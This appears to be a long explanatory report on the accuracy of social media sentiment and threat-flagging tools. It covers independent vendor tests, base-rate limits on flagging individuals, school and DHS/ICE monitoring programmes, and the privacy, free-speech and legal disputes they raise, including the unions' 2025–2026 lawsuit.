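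Neutral posts can raise a tool's accuracy score. Around 2010 the British research firm FreshMinds tested seven monitoring tools on comments about Starbucks, as reported in Research Live's *Automated sentiment analysis gives poor showing in accuracy test*. The tools were 60 to 80 percent accurate. But about 80 percent of the comments were neutral, so a program that called everything neutral would have matched the best tool. When FreshMinds checked only the comments that the tools had called positive or negative, the tools were correct about 30 percent of the time. Several readers objected that FreshMinds had not trained the tools on the subject first. FreshMinds replied that many customers don't train them either.

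### Independent comparisons of commercial tools

Most independent tests of named products were done before vendors added language models, so their figures do not measure what is on sale in late 2026. The tests still show how far a product can fall short of its advertising and how much results vary between products.

Crimson Hexagon, now part of Brandwatch, was one of the companies that commented on the Starbucks test. Its representative said its method was 97 percent accurate when checked by hand. In *Can Social Media Listening Platforms' Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted?*, Hayes, Britt and colleagues (2020) compared the tool's labels with people's on 10,000 random posts about a Nike advertisement featuring the American footballer Colin Kaepernick, and found it "woefully unreliable" at recognising brands, sentiment and emotions. The two results may be partly compatible, because the company's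 original method estimated totals, which can be right even when individual labels are wrong. However, customers who clicked on a post would have seen its individual label.

In their 2020 test, Ermakova and colleagues found IBM's service the most accurate at 79 percent, followed by Google's at 73, Amazon's at 69, Microsoft's at 62, MeaningCloud's at 53 and Lexalytics' at 52. About 63 percent of the tweets were complaints, so a program that labelled every tweet negative would have beaten the last three. The researchers had also removed about 1,100 tweets that human labellers had classified with low confidence, which probably raised all six scores.

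The second round of that study shows that error rates measured on one set of tweets may not hold for another. When Google's service labelled a tweet negative, it was right 92 percent of the time on the airline tweets, 46 percent on a separate set about Southwest Airlines and 32 percent on a set of general tweets. Negative tweets were rarer in the second and third sets, which lowers these percentages, but the service also made more mistakes. The published figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 11 percent of the non-negative tweets as negative in the first set, 15 percent in the second and half in the third.

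Commercial tools also disagree with one another. In August 2019, staff at the advertising group Publicis gave five monitoring tools the same query about craft beer without telling the vendors. The Social Intelligence Lab, a professional association, published the results. Of the 496 tweets that at least three tools had collected, the tools agreed on the label for only 44 percent. Three tools rated 37, 42 and 48 percent of posts positive, and the other two rated fewer positive. Each tool also gave different labels to nearly identical posts. Publicis did not compare the tools' labels with human ones, so the test doesn't show which tool was right. Meltwater, which had bought one of the five, told The Social Intelligence Lab that its product had since improved.

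Jung and colleagues ran a larger test on 5,880 news stories and 60,000 comments, all in English, from a news organisation's social media accounts. After they left out posts that a service had labelled mixed, the services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all gave the same label to 46.6 percent of the rest. Amazon's service labelled 19 percent of the organisation's Facebook stories negative, while Google's labelled 69 percent negative. Part of that gap arose because the researchers counted every Google score below zero as negative, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas Ermakova and colleagues counted only scores below −0.25.

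On film reviews, the same four services agreed much more often, 85 percent of the time, but that figure excludes about 12,800 of the 15,000 reviews, which the researchers dropped because Amazon's or Microsoft's service had labelled them mixed. The researchers also suspected that some vendors had trained on these reviews, which anyone can download. A buyer should therefore test tools on posts that the vendor has never had.

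Palomino, Varma and colleagues compared seven sentiment tools, judged none reliable enough to use alone, and suggested trusting a label only where several tools agree. The film reviews partly support this, since the label was right on 97 percent of the reviews on which all four services agreed. But the water company would then have no labels for the posts that are hardest to interpret, which are often sarcastic complaints. The company should also give every tool the same posts. *Examining Implications of Search Query Construction on Sentiment* repeated five advertising studies with Brandwatch and found that rewording the query could change the sentiment result.

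NATO's assessment by Grizāne and colleagues is useful for comparing monitoring tools, but not for judging their accuracy. Its 13 criteria are the platforms covered, news, historical data, keyword search, AI features, charts, alerts, posting, mobile use, customer support, a trial period, API access and price. The researchers interviewed vendors, tried demonstrations and read user reviews, but did not measure error rates. They noted that some companies would not disclose how their software worked. Brandwatch, Meltwater and Digimind offered no trial period at the time, so their customers would have had to negotiate a test.

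### What to put in the contract

A buyer has the most influence before signing. These questions belong in the contract, with the answers written in:

- Which posts did the vendor use to measure its accuracy figure, from which platforms, languages and years? What share were neutral, and what happened to the posts that people disagreed about?
- Will the vendor run the buyer's own labelled posts through the product before the buyer pays, and return a label for each?
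- Can the buyer export the label and score of every post, including those the tool did not flag? Without the unflagged posts, nobody can measure recall. The Publicis team could export only samples from some of its tools.
- What does the tool do with posts it cannot classify? IBM's service returned no label for about 2,400 of the 60,000 comments in the test by Jung and colleagues. If a tool counts such posts as neutral, its charts will look calmer than they should.
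- How much notice will the vendor give before it changes the model, and can the buyer run the old and new versions side by side for a month?
- Can the buyer leave without a penalty if recall on an agreed sample falls below an agreed figure? Service agreements usually promise uptime. The services that Ermakova and colleagues tested guaranteed between 99.5 and 99.995 percent, which is no help if the labels are wrong.

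The company should not use the tool at all if two people have rewritten the definitions twice and still disagree on half of the posts that either of them calls negative, because no tool can be right about a category that its users can't recognise. Nor should it use the tool if the flagged posts contain hardly more complaints than posts picked at random. The water company's tool passes this second test, since 47 percent of the flagged posts in its sample were complaints, compared with 10 percent of all posts.

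The company should also stop if the tool flags more posts than the staff can read, or if it finds far fewer complaints in one language or district and the gap remains in a larger sample. If the range for recall includes figures too low for the job, the company needs to label more posts before it decides. For example, if the tool misses five complaints and its measured recall is 79 percent, its true recall could be anywhere from about 60 to just over 90 percent. That range may be acceptable for a monthly report, but it is not acceptable for spotting illness. Until the tool passes, staff can read 400 random posts a month and use only those to report the share of negative posts.

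## Flagging individual people as threats or risks

A charity may want to know which people on a social network are suicidal, and a police force may want to know which ones intend violence. In both cases the tool has to judge individuals, and the people it is looking for are rare. This limits how often a flag can be right, even if the tool is very good.

### Why most flagged people are harmless

Suppose a tool examines 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who pose a real threat. The tool has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, far lower than the 11 to 50 percent implied by tests of Google's sentiment service. It flags 90 of the 100 real threats, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Although the tool is 99 percent accurate, fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags is a threat.

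The table shows how far the false positive rate has to fall before most flags are right.

| False positive rate | Real threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If the tool wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless people, it still flags about eleven of them for each real threat. For half of the flagged people to be threats, it could wrongly flag only one in every 11,000 harmless people.

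Language models on sale in late 2026 recognise jokes and context much better than older classifiers and would certainly make fewer mistakes. It would still take a large test to show that a tool wrongly flags fewer than 0.01 percent of harmless accounts. By the statistical rule of three, testers would have to check 30,000 such accounts without finding a single wrong flag before they could say the rate was probably that low.

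Testing such a tool also requires people whose intentions the testers know. Two people can agree that a post contains a threat without knowing whether its author would have acted. If police visit someone the tool flagged and nothing happens afterwards, the visit may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been any danger, so the outcome doesn't show whether the tool was right.

Recall is equally hard to establish, because dangerous people do not always announce their plans. A US Secret Service study by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil (1999) examined 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent figures in the United States since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or to law enforcement. Many had hinted at their plans to someone else, and some of those hints might now appear in public posts. A tool that looks only for explicit threats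 would still miss most such people.

Medical researchers have the same trouble even with far better data. Bradley Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 models for predicting suicides and suicide attempts. Most had good overall accuracy, but when they flagged a patient as likely to die by suicide, most were right in 1 percent of cases or fewer.

A tool's flags are more likely to be right when something else has already narrowed the group. Suppose employees report 200 people who sent them menacing messages, and 40 of them are serious. Harmless people in this group write much like the dangerous ones, so the tool might wrongly flag 20 percent of them. It would flag 36 serious people and 32 others, so just over half of its flags would be right. A tool with a far higher error rate is therefore more useful on reported messages than a very good one on a million strangers.

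### What human review can repair

Vendors and agencies usually respond to such figures by saying that a person checks every flag. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the border and immigration agencies, told its staff that high-impact uses of AI "must have appropriate human oversight", according to CALÓ News. A reviewer can dismiss a flagged song lyric, news report or remark about a video game in seconds.

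Suppose reviewers correctly clear 95 percent of the harmless people in the first example and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the real threats. Of the 10,089 flagged people, 500 harmless ones and 81 threats remain, so about one in seven is a threat. At ten minutes per person, reviewing everyone flagged would take almost 1,700 hours. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the share of threats to about three quarters, but only if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely.

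Review can't recover the ten threats that the tool never flagged, because reviewers never see them. Review also works badly when reviewers have more to fear from clearing someone than from passing the case on. This happened in a case that involved no software. In January 2010 Paul Chambers, a British man worried that snow would stop his flight, joked on Twitter about blowing up Robin Hood Airport. Airport security staff judged the threat not credible but told the police anyway, because their procedure required it. Almost everyone who handled the case could see that the post was a joke, but the police arrested Chambers, a court convicted him and he lost his job. The High Court overturned the conviction in 2012.

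Human reviewers can also misread posts. In January 2012, border officers in Los Angeles detained Leigh Van Bryan, a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", meaning that he would party there. The officers sent him home even though they could question him face to face, which most reviewers of online posts cannot do.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone who signed up received an email when a person they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that might indicate suicidal feelings, such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". The people whose tweets it scanned had not signed up, and the app did not tell them when it sent an alert.

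The charity launched Radar without publishing how often its alerts were right, and acknowledged that the app was not yet good at recognising sarcasm or jokes. Alerting a follower made some sense, because a friend may know at once whether a tweet is serious, but a follower can also be a stranger, an employer or someone who is harassing the author. Critics, many of whom had mental health problems, said the app would alert bullies when their victims were most vulnerable. Some said they would stop writing about their feelings on Twitter.

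Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

Whether an alert was correct depended on what the charity was looking for. In a survey of England that year, about 5 percent of adults said they had thought of suicide in the past year, and roughly one person in 10,000 in the UK died by suicide. Suppose a tool with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent examined 100,000 accounts. If it looked for the 5,000 people with suicidal thoughts, it would flag 4,500 of them and 950 others, so more than four in five flags would be right. If it looked for the ten people who would die by suicide, it would flag nine of them and 1,000 others. Such a tool could therefore help someone decide whom to offer a kind word, but it would be useless for deciding whether to send the police to a person's door. Radar, which matched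 phrases, surely had higher error rates than this.

### Social Sentinel and monitoring in schools

Social Sentinel, a Vermont company, sold American schools and colleges a service that scanned public posts for signs of violence or self-harm connected with the institution and alerted staff there. In 2019 Education Week described alerts that a Texas school district had received. Some of them flagged tweets that an employee could quickly dismiss, about a film called *Shooter*, a college basketball team's shooting clinic, and someone's delight that their credit score was "shooting UP".

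Social Sentinel did not publish error rates that a buyer could check, and a count of false alarms would not show how many students in trouble it had missed. In 2022 the Dallas Morning News and the Investigative Reporting Program at the University of California, Berkeley, found that at least 37 colleges had used the service since 2015, some of them to monitor protests. The company had publicly denied that it was a surveillance tool, while its representatives promoted it to colleges as a way to deal with protests. Protesters far outnumber would-be attackers on a campus, so the service could find protesters much more easily.

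The best figures on school monitoring are for Gaggle, a product that scans what students write and store in their school accounts, not what they post on social networks. Using public records, the Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, alerts about some 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged nearly two thirds of the incidents to be of no concern, and more than 200 of those false alarms came from homework.

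That leaves roughly one alert in three that officials thought worth attention, much better than the calculation for violent threats would suggest. Gaggle also looks for more common problems, such as bullying and depression, and has people screen material before it alerts a school. The figure doesn't account for students the software missed, and the school still wrongly questioned, or at least looked into, hundreds of children. In one photography class, the software reported nudity and removed students' pictures from their accounts. Students who had kept copies were able to show that the pictures contained no nudity.

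A mistake can do a child serious harm. The same report described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose school's monitoring software picked up an offensive joke she had made in an online chat. Police arrested her, and she was strip-searched and spent a night in a cell.

### The Department of Homeland Security's screening pilots

From late 2015, DHS tested whether social media could help it screen applicants for refugee status and other immigration benefits. The software had to match each applicant to an account before anyone could judge the posts. This adds a source of error, because even a correct reading of the wrong person's account doesn't help screen the applicant.

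In February 2017 the department's inspector general, its internal auditor, reported on the pilots. At US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides such applications, an automated tool proposed accounts that did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check them by hand. The agency concluded that manual checking worked better, but it had never decided how many correct matches would count as success, so it had no standard for judging the tool. Common Dreams' *How ICE and Other DHS Agencies Mine Social Media* (2019) reports that the audit covered seven pilots and found that DHS had set up no way to measure whether any of them worked.

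Common Dreams also describes a 2016 DHS brief on four programmes for vetting refugees. In three of them, social media accounts "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom officials already had such concerns about. This is a worrying sign about recall, because a method that finds no clear links for people already under suspicion is unlikely to do better with others.

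The government expanded the screening anyway. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants, planned software that would use online information to predict which visitors might become terrorists or criminals. In November 2017, 54 computer scientists and other experts warned that no method could measure such traits reliably. They also warned that because terrorism is so rare, even the most accurate model possible would flag a great many innocent people. ICE dropped the predictive software the following year, the Washington Post reported.

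In 2019 the State Department began asking nearly all visa applicants, about 15 million people a year, for their social media usernames. Internal documents released in 2023 showed that intelligence officials had found this information of little or no help in screening for terrorism. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, observes in its report *Social Media Monitoring* that officials rarely discuss how well the Department of Homeland Security's programmes work when they testify about them to Congress.

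### What ICE asked for

ICE also monitors social media to protect itself. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) reported that the agency was looking for a contractor to find threats against its leaders, staff and buildings. ICE said in its statement of objectives that such threats had increased over two years, that many began on social media, and that they had since led to physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes.

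Attacks on the agency do happen. In September 2025 a gunman fired on the ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. Investigators learned of his hatred for the agency from handwritten notes they found afterwards, which social media monitoring could not have detected.

Besides a list of threats, ICE asked for sentiment analysis of social media and the "total number of negative references to ICE". It also asked for "psychological profiles" and an analysis of whether people who made threats had a "proclivity for violence".

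Sentiment is a poor way to look for threats. Suppose people write 100,000 posts about ICE in a day, of which 60,000 are negative and 10 contain a real threat. Even if the tool labels every post correctly and all ten threats are among the negative posts, reading only those posts raises the share of threats from one in 10,000 to one in 6,000. A rise in negative posts may mean only that the agency is unpopular. The count would also include posts by people who are furious that somebody attacked an ICE officer, because a post's sentiment can differ from its stance toward the agency.

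A "proclivity for violence" is harder to judge than a threat. ICE listed signs that a person might carry out a threat, including pictures of weapons, references to violent acts, and "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Hunters, crime novelists and war reporters would show some of these signs, as would many people who admire a group that the person reading their posts considers violent. Two trained employees of a water company can disagree on whether a post about a bill is negative, so analysts are likely to disagree on whether a stranger feels empathy for a violent group. ICE did not ask the contractor to measure how often analysts disagreed.

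A request from the Colorado Department of State for a similar service shows that threats can be defined more narrowly. It covered threats of violence or injury to the state's Secretary of State, the Secretary's family and other people on a list, and referred to a "concrete threat to life or injury". Analysts using this definition would still disagree about some posts, but they would be looking for the same thing and would have no reason to count criticism as a threat.

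The 15-page statement of objectives doesn't set a required precision, recall or false positive rate, or require the tool to be tested on labelled posts before use. The closest requirement is that ICE's experts must agree that reports are "complete and correct" before the agency accepts them. The experts can catch a wrong name in a report this way, but not a threat that the contractor missed. The contractor also has to write its own quality control plan within 15 business days. ICE reserved the right to audit the work for compliance with the contract, but it can't use those audits to enforce an error rate because the contract doesn't set one.

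When the contractor identifies the person behind an account, it has to summarise how it did so, which lets ICE check the match before acting on it. Contractors may read what people post but may not interact with them. This limits how intrusive the monitoring can be, but it also means that an analyst who can't tell whether a post is a joke can't ask the person who wrote it.

ICE set much more exact requirements for speed than for accuracy. The contractor had to file daily reports by 11 a.m., even when it had nothing to report, and had 24 hours to report a threat it had found. In October 2025, the agency set out plans for another team, which would research people it wanted to arrest. ICE expected contractors to finish at least three quarters of those cases on time, and the best contractors to finish about 95 percent, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance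 Team to Hunt People Down*. A contractor could meet these targets with wrong answers. In an older document for a tool called SocialNet, ICE (2023) did ask for a database that could run searches "accurately and near real time", but that concerns whether a search returns the right records, not whether a judgement about someone is right.

The Intercept found the request almost identical to one from 2020. The list of sites to monitor included Vine and StumbleUpon, which had closed in 2017 and 2018, so someone had evidently copied the list without checking it. The 2020 request led to a contract with a company called Barbaricum, which did the work until September 2025 for about $6 million. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows that Barbaricum billed for the equivalent of two to four full-time staff a year. Five years of that work should have produced thousands of flagged posts that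 ICE could have used to measure how often its contractor was right. The new request did not mention any such results.

### What ICE bought

ICE rewrote the request before choosing a company, so the final contract may include an accuracy requirement even though the first document did not. In May 2025 the agency completed a new work statement that named nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, and asked the contractor to monitor "all social media activities" on them, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). The contractor would still label posts about the agency as positive, neutral or negative and report criticism every day. It would also track individual users' emotions and topics over weeks or months.

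In June the agency looked for small businesses that could do the work. ICE's *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025) allowed each company five pages to describe its abilities. The notice's questions covered the company's size, small-business status, federal registration and existing government contracts, but not how often the company's flags had been right.

Sixteen companies bid, and in September 2025 ICE chose Amivero, a Virginia firm. HigherGov (2025) lists the order as worth up to $8,186,089 over three years, with $3.4 million committed by October 2025, and estimates that it pays for about 16 full-time staff. The maximum value works out to about $2.7 million a year, compared with $1.1 million for Barbaricum. More staff can review more flags, but 16 people spending ten minutes on each of the 10,089 accounts in the first example would still need 13 working days to review them all once.

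ICE also bought software. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reported that ICE bought five years of licences for Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform that the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use, for $5.7 million. In September 2025, ICE bought two products from Penlink for $2 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). One of them, Tangles, can analyse the sentiment of a chosen person's posts and keep a watch list of accounts. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) described a new contract for Hootsuite that included AI monitoring, image recognition and the analysis of old posts. *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) reported on a leaked memo in which ICE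 employees were told that a new AI service would protect them. Some employees feared that the agency could use it to find whistleblowers.

A purchase doesn't show which of a product's features ICE uses. Hootsuite, for example, is best known as software for publishing and managing an organisation's own posts, so a press office might use it without looking at a critic's account.

### What is known to be in use

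*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises an investigation of the programme that the Christian Science Monitor published with the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, on 1 December 2026. The reporters relied largely on ICE's assessment of the privacy risks and on the May 2025 work statement, which allows contractors to create psychological profiles and search for deleted posts. These documents are good evidence of what contractors are allowed to do, but not of how often they do it.

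The evidence about daily practice comes mostly from people who have worked on the programme. A Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026, based on contractors, former agents and federal documents, found that contractors prepare daily reports and files on individuals, and that the programme had drawn in American citizens and groups that warn their neighbours about ICE's activities. The Currency's *How ICE is weaponizing social media against its critics* includes part of this investigation. In PBS's *ICE is watching how the agency tracks its social media critics*, a journalist explains that contractors look for possible threats to ICE's employees and for speech that could disrupt its operations. Searching for both will flag many people whom nobody suspects of planning violence.

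| Task | Requested | Bought | Reported in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reports and alerts | Yes | Yes, from Amivero | Yes |
| Files on individuals | Yes | Yes, from Amivero | Yes |
| Sentiment labels | Yes | Yes, in the work statement for Amivero's contract and in Tangles | Not confirmed |
| Psychological profiles | Yes | Yes, in the same work statement | Not confirmed |
| Judging a "proclivity for violence" | Yes, in the first request | Unclear | Not confirmed |

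DHS denies conducting mass surveillance. It says it uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties, and that its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence. ICE's privacy assessment describes searches for threat-related keywords, which would be much narrower than monitoring "all social media activities". If contractors search only for threatening words, a larger share of the posts they read will be real threats, but that share will still be low because jokes, quotations and news reports contain the same words.

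DHS says that death threats against its officers have risen by 8,000 percent since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. That means 81 times as many, which could be a rise from 1 to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. YAC News reports that DHS would not give the annual count when asked. The percentage may be correct, but without the count, no one can estimate how rare real threats are among the posts that ICE's contractors read, and so how many of their flags are likely to be wrong.

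The known cases don't show how accurate this flagging is. In June 2026 two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes videos and other posts for social media, while she was working at a polling station in New York. They gave her a written warning about a post that identified the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. DHS later said that Gonyea had published the agent's home address. She denies it, has reportedly not been charged, and has filed a public records request for the evidence. Because the two sides disagree about what the post contained, nobody outside the department can tell whether the flag was correct.

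Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people the government investigated over their posts, told the Wall Street Journal that she had seen "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients are unlikely to be typical of the people flagged, because those who really did threaten an officer may have been prosecuted or may not have gone to a civil rights group for help. DHS can cite genuine threats, but those examples don't show what share of its flags they make up. ICE could estimate that share by having someone outside the agency review the cases of 400 flagged people, chosen at random from a year of its contractors' reports, and publishing how many had made a real threat.

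## Privacy, free speech and the law

Even when a monitoring tool is accurate, its operator needs a good reason, and usually a legal basis, to collect posts. People disagree about how good that reason must be, because anyone can already read a public post.

### One post and a million posts

People who see little wrong with monitoring argue that users chose to publish their posts. A water company employee who reads a complaint about brown water does nothing that a neighbour or a journalist couldn't do, and customers who want fewer readers can limit a post to their friends. A program that counts complaints and discards the names examines each customer less closely than a clerk reading the posts would. Some officials would also fail in their duties if they didn't look. A fire service that ignored posts from people inside a burning building would deserve criticism. DHS argued, when explaining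 why it asks foreign travellers about their accounts, that it would be irresponsible, given its mission, not to ask for this information and review it.

Critics of monitoring accept that anyone may read a public post, but they object to someone collecting thousands of posts, combining them and keeping them. Suppose a customer posts about a dry tap on Elm Street in March, a church raffle in May, a hospital waiting room in June and a run of night shifts in July. Together, these posts reveal her street, her probable religion, a possible illness and the hours when her house is empty, though she never published them as a list. A neighbour would have had to follow her for months to compile that list, but software can do it for every customer at once.

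Collected data can also reveal things that a person never posted. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of the pages that more than 58,000 American volunteers had "liked" on Facebook. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, it was right 88 percent of the time, although fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked anything openly connected with gay groups. Picking a few people out of a crowd is much harder than telling two apart, so the same model would make many mistakes if used to label named individuals, and a wrong label could harm a person as much as a correct one.

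Judges have disagreed about whether police may keep records of people's public protests. British police kept records of protests attended by John Catt, a peace campaigner in his eighties with no criminal record. The UK Supreme Court ruled this lawful in 2015, partly because he had protested in public. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the police had violated his right to private life by keeping information about his political opinions with no clear time limit.

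The argument that posts are already public is convincing when it is used to justify reading them, or counting them without keeping names. It is much weaker as a justification for keeping a searchable file on a named person, because that person never published such a file.

### Six tests before collecting

European data protection law turns this dispute into practical tests, and American agencies use similar ones in their privacy guidance. DHS acknowledged in its slides *DPIAC Social Media* that no law expressly authorises it to use social media, and that each use must be linked to an office's mission and legal powers. The table applies six tests to the water company.

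| Test | Question for the operator | An answer the water company could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What are the posts for? | Finding faults in the supply, and nothing else |
| Necessity | Could it learn this by collecting less? | Phone calls and pressure sensors miss some faults that posts reveal |
| Proportion | Does the benefit justify the harm to people who did nothing wrong? | A wrong flag costs an employee a few seconds of reading |
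| Retention | When will it delete the posts and labels? | Posts after 30 days; totals without names can stay |
| Notice | How will people find out? | A notice on its website and its social media accounts |
| Correction | How can someone challenge a mistake? | An address that a person answers |

A tool's error rates affect whether collecting posts is necessary, because collection isn't necessary for a purpose the tool can't achieve, however important that purpose is. David Omand, a former intelligence official who helped coin the term "social media intelligence", listed a reasonable prospect of success among the conditions for intelligence work in his book *Securing the State* (2010). The Department of Homeland Security could not show that its early screening pilots had such a prospect, because it had never decided what would count as success.

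Whether monitoring is proportionate depends on how many harmless people the tool flags for each real threat. The tool that examined a million accounts flagged 111 harmless people for each real threat, while the one that examined only reported messages flagged fewer than one. Both served the same purpose, but only the second is easy to justify, even though its false positive rate was 20 times higher. An operator who hasn't measured these rates can't honestly claim to have weighed the harm.

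Retention makes errors accumulate. Suppose a tool checks a million harmless accounts every month and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000 people. If the operator deletes flags after a month, it never holds more than about 1,000 wrong ones. If it keeps them for five years and the mistakes fall on people at random, the share of people with at least one wrong flag is

1 − 0.999^60 = 5.8 percent

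or about 58,000 people. The real number would be lower, because a tool tends to misread the same people repeatedly, though this would make those people look more suspicious each time.

People need to know about a label before they can challenge it. Operators should also write down their purpose before collecting data, because the purpose tends to widen once the data exists. ScheerPost's *Always Watching* (2025) calls this mission creep and gives the example of spyware that governments justified as a tool against terrorism and later used on journalists and activists.

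### What the US Constitution protects

The First Amendment protects free speech from the government, not from private companies, so it would apply to a city-owned water company monitoring its customers but not to a privately owned one.

The First Amendment protects harsh criticism of an agency but not true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about Facebook messages sent to a singer, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the sender at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening. A classifier has only the words, so even a perfect label for threatening language would not show whether the sender met that standard.

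The government violates the First Amendment if it punishes people for their point of view. Monitoring that has not yet led to punishment is harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court considered an Army programme that gathered information on civilian protests, much of it from news reports and public meetings. By five votes to four, the justices held that people could not sue merely because the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a specific harm, either present or threatened.

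The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in 1967 that it doesn't cover what someone knowingly exposes to the public. The best argument for extending it to collections of posts comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records, nearly 13,000 points, from his phone company. The court ruled that they needed a warrant because the records together revealed so much about his life, even though other people could have seen him at each place. The comparison is imperfect because people choose what to post, while phones transmit location data automatically. Courts have generally not required a warrant for public posts.

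Agencies may also buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. Patel and Ruppert explain in *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* that DHS does not think the warrant rule applies to location data it buys from a broker. They work at the Brennan Center, which campaigns against such monitoring, and argue that the government can combine purchased location data with posts and photographs to build detailed files on people not suspected of a crime.

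### ICE's privacy assessment

American agencies have to assess how new information systems affect privacy. ICE completed such an assessment in August 2025 for the tools it uses to defend its staff and buildings (its "protective mission"). According to Patel and Ruppert, ICE stated that the tools would track threats to the agency. In *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*, Krištopaitytė (2026) reports that two ICE units monitor public posts, and that ICE tells users in a document that they can opt out by not posting.

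That position follows from the argument that authors choose their readers. On this view, someone who knows about the monitoring and posts anyway has accepted it. But few people read privacy assessments, and publishing one doesn't notify the people whose posts a contractor has collected. People also can't stop friends from posting about them. And staying silent is the harm that the First Amendment exists to prevent, so offering it as the way to avoid monitoring makes the free speech problem worse.

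Much depends on how ICE defines a threat. Patel and Ruppert examined the four examples in an ICE press release about death threats. One poster promised to start "observing, tailing, recording and reporting" officers, which they consider lawful. The same person also agreed with a commenter who hoped the country would go back to hanging traitors, which they concede might be a threat. ICE picked these examples, so they can't show how its contractors treat other posts, but they show how much room there is to disagree about what counts as a threat.

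Another law, the Privacy Act of 1974, forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents use their First Amendment rights, unless the person agrees, a law specifically allows it, or the records fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. ICE can argue that looking for threats falls within the last exception. A daily count of negative posts would be harder to justify that way, at least if the count stayed linked to the accounts.

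### The unions' lawsuit

In October 2025 three labour unions, representing car workers, communications workers and teachers, sued the State Department and DHS in a federal court in New York. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the two departments use automated tools to find noncitizens who express views the government dislikes, and threaten them with deportation to silence the rest. The complaint covers visa and green card holders living lawfully in the United States. The unions want the court to stop the programme and make the government delete the records it has created.

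In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York replied that no single programme exists. It argued that the unions had combined public statements, media reports and a handful of arrests involving agencies that use different technologies for different purposes. US Citizenship and Immigration Services completed 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, but the government's lawyers said the unions had not identified one immigration benefit it refused as a result. They also said the agencies had not used surveillance technology to find the three permanent residents whose arrests the unions described.

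The lawyers mainly argued, however, that the court could not hear the case. Immigration law sends disputes over deportation first to immigration judges and then to appeals courts. The lawyers also cited *Laird* to argue that no union member faced a threat immediate enough to justify a lawsuit. The motion did not address whether the First Amendment would allow the monitoring that the unions describe.

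On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' lawsuit over the Trump administration's social media surveillance, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. Femia (2026), one of its lawyers, argues that the monitoring forces noncitizens to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status. The ruling allows the unions to try to prove that, but it doesn't decide whether the monitoring is lawful. The case was still open in December 2026.

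### Subpoenas for critics' names

An agency that wants to know who wrote an anonymous post can ask the platform for the name, email address and internet address behind the account.

EFF reports that from early 2025, DHS and ICE sent such demands to companies including Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord under a section of the Tariff Act of 1930. That section lets officials demand records to work out customs duties on imported goods. In May 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged one of these demands on behalf of a man who regularly criticises DHS online. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Doe v. Mullin* (2026), such a summons needs approval only from DHS, not from a judge. The company can refuse, and DHS then has to ask a court to enforce the summons.

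In an earlier case, DHS wanted Meta to identify the people behind a community watch group that posted pictures of agents' faces, number plates and weapons. According to Briefly's *Lawsuit*, DHS argued that the posts amounted to threatening agents to obstruct their work. DHS later withdrew the demand, so the court never decided whether a customs law could justify it. The government also withdrew a customs summons in 2017, a day after Twitter sued over it.

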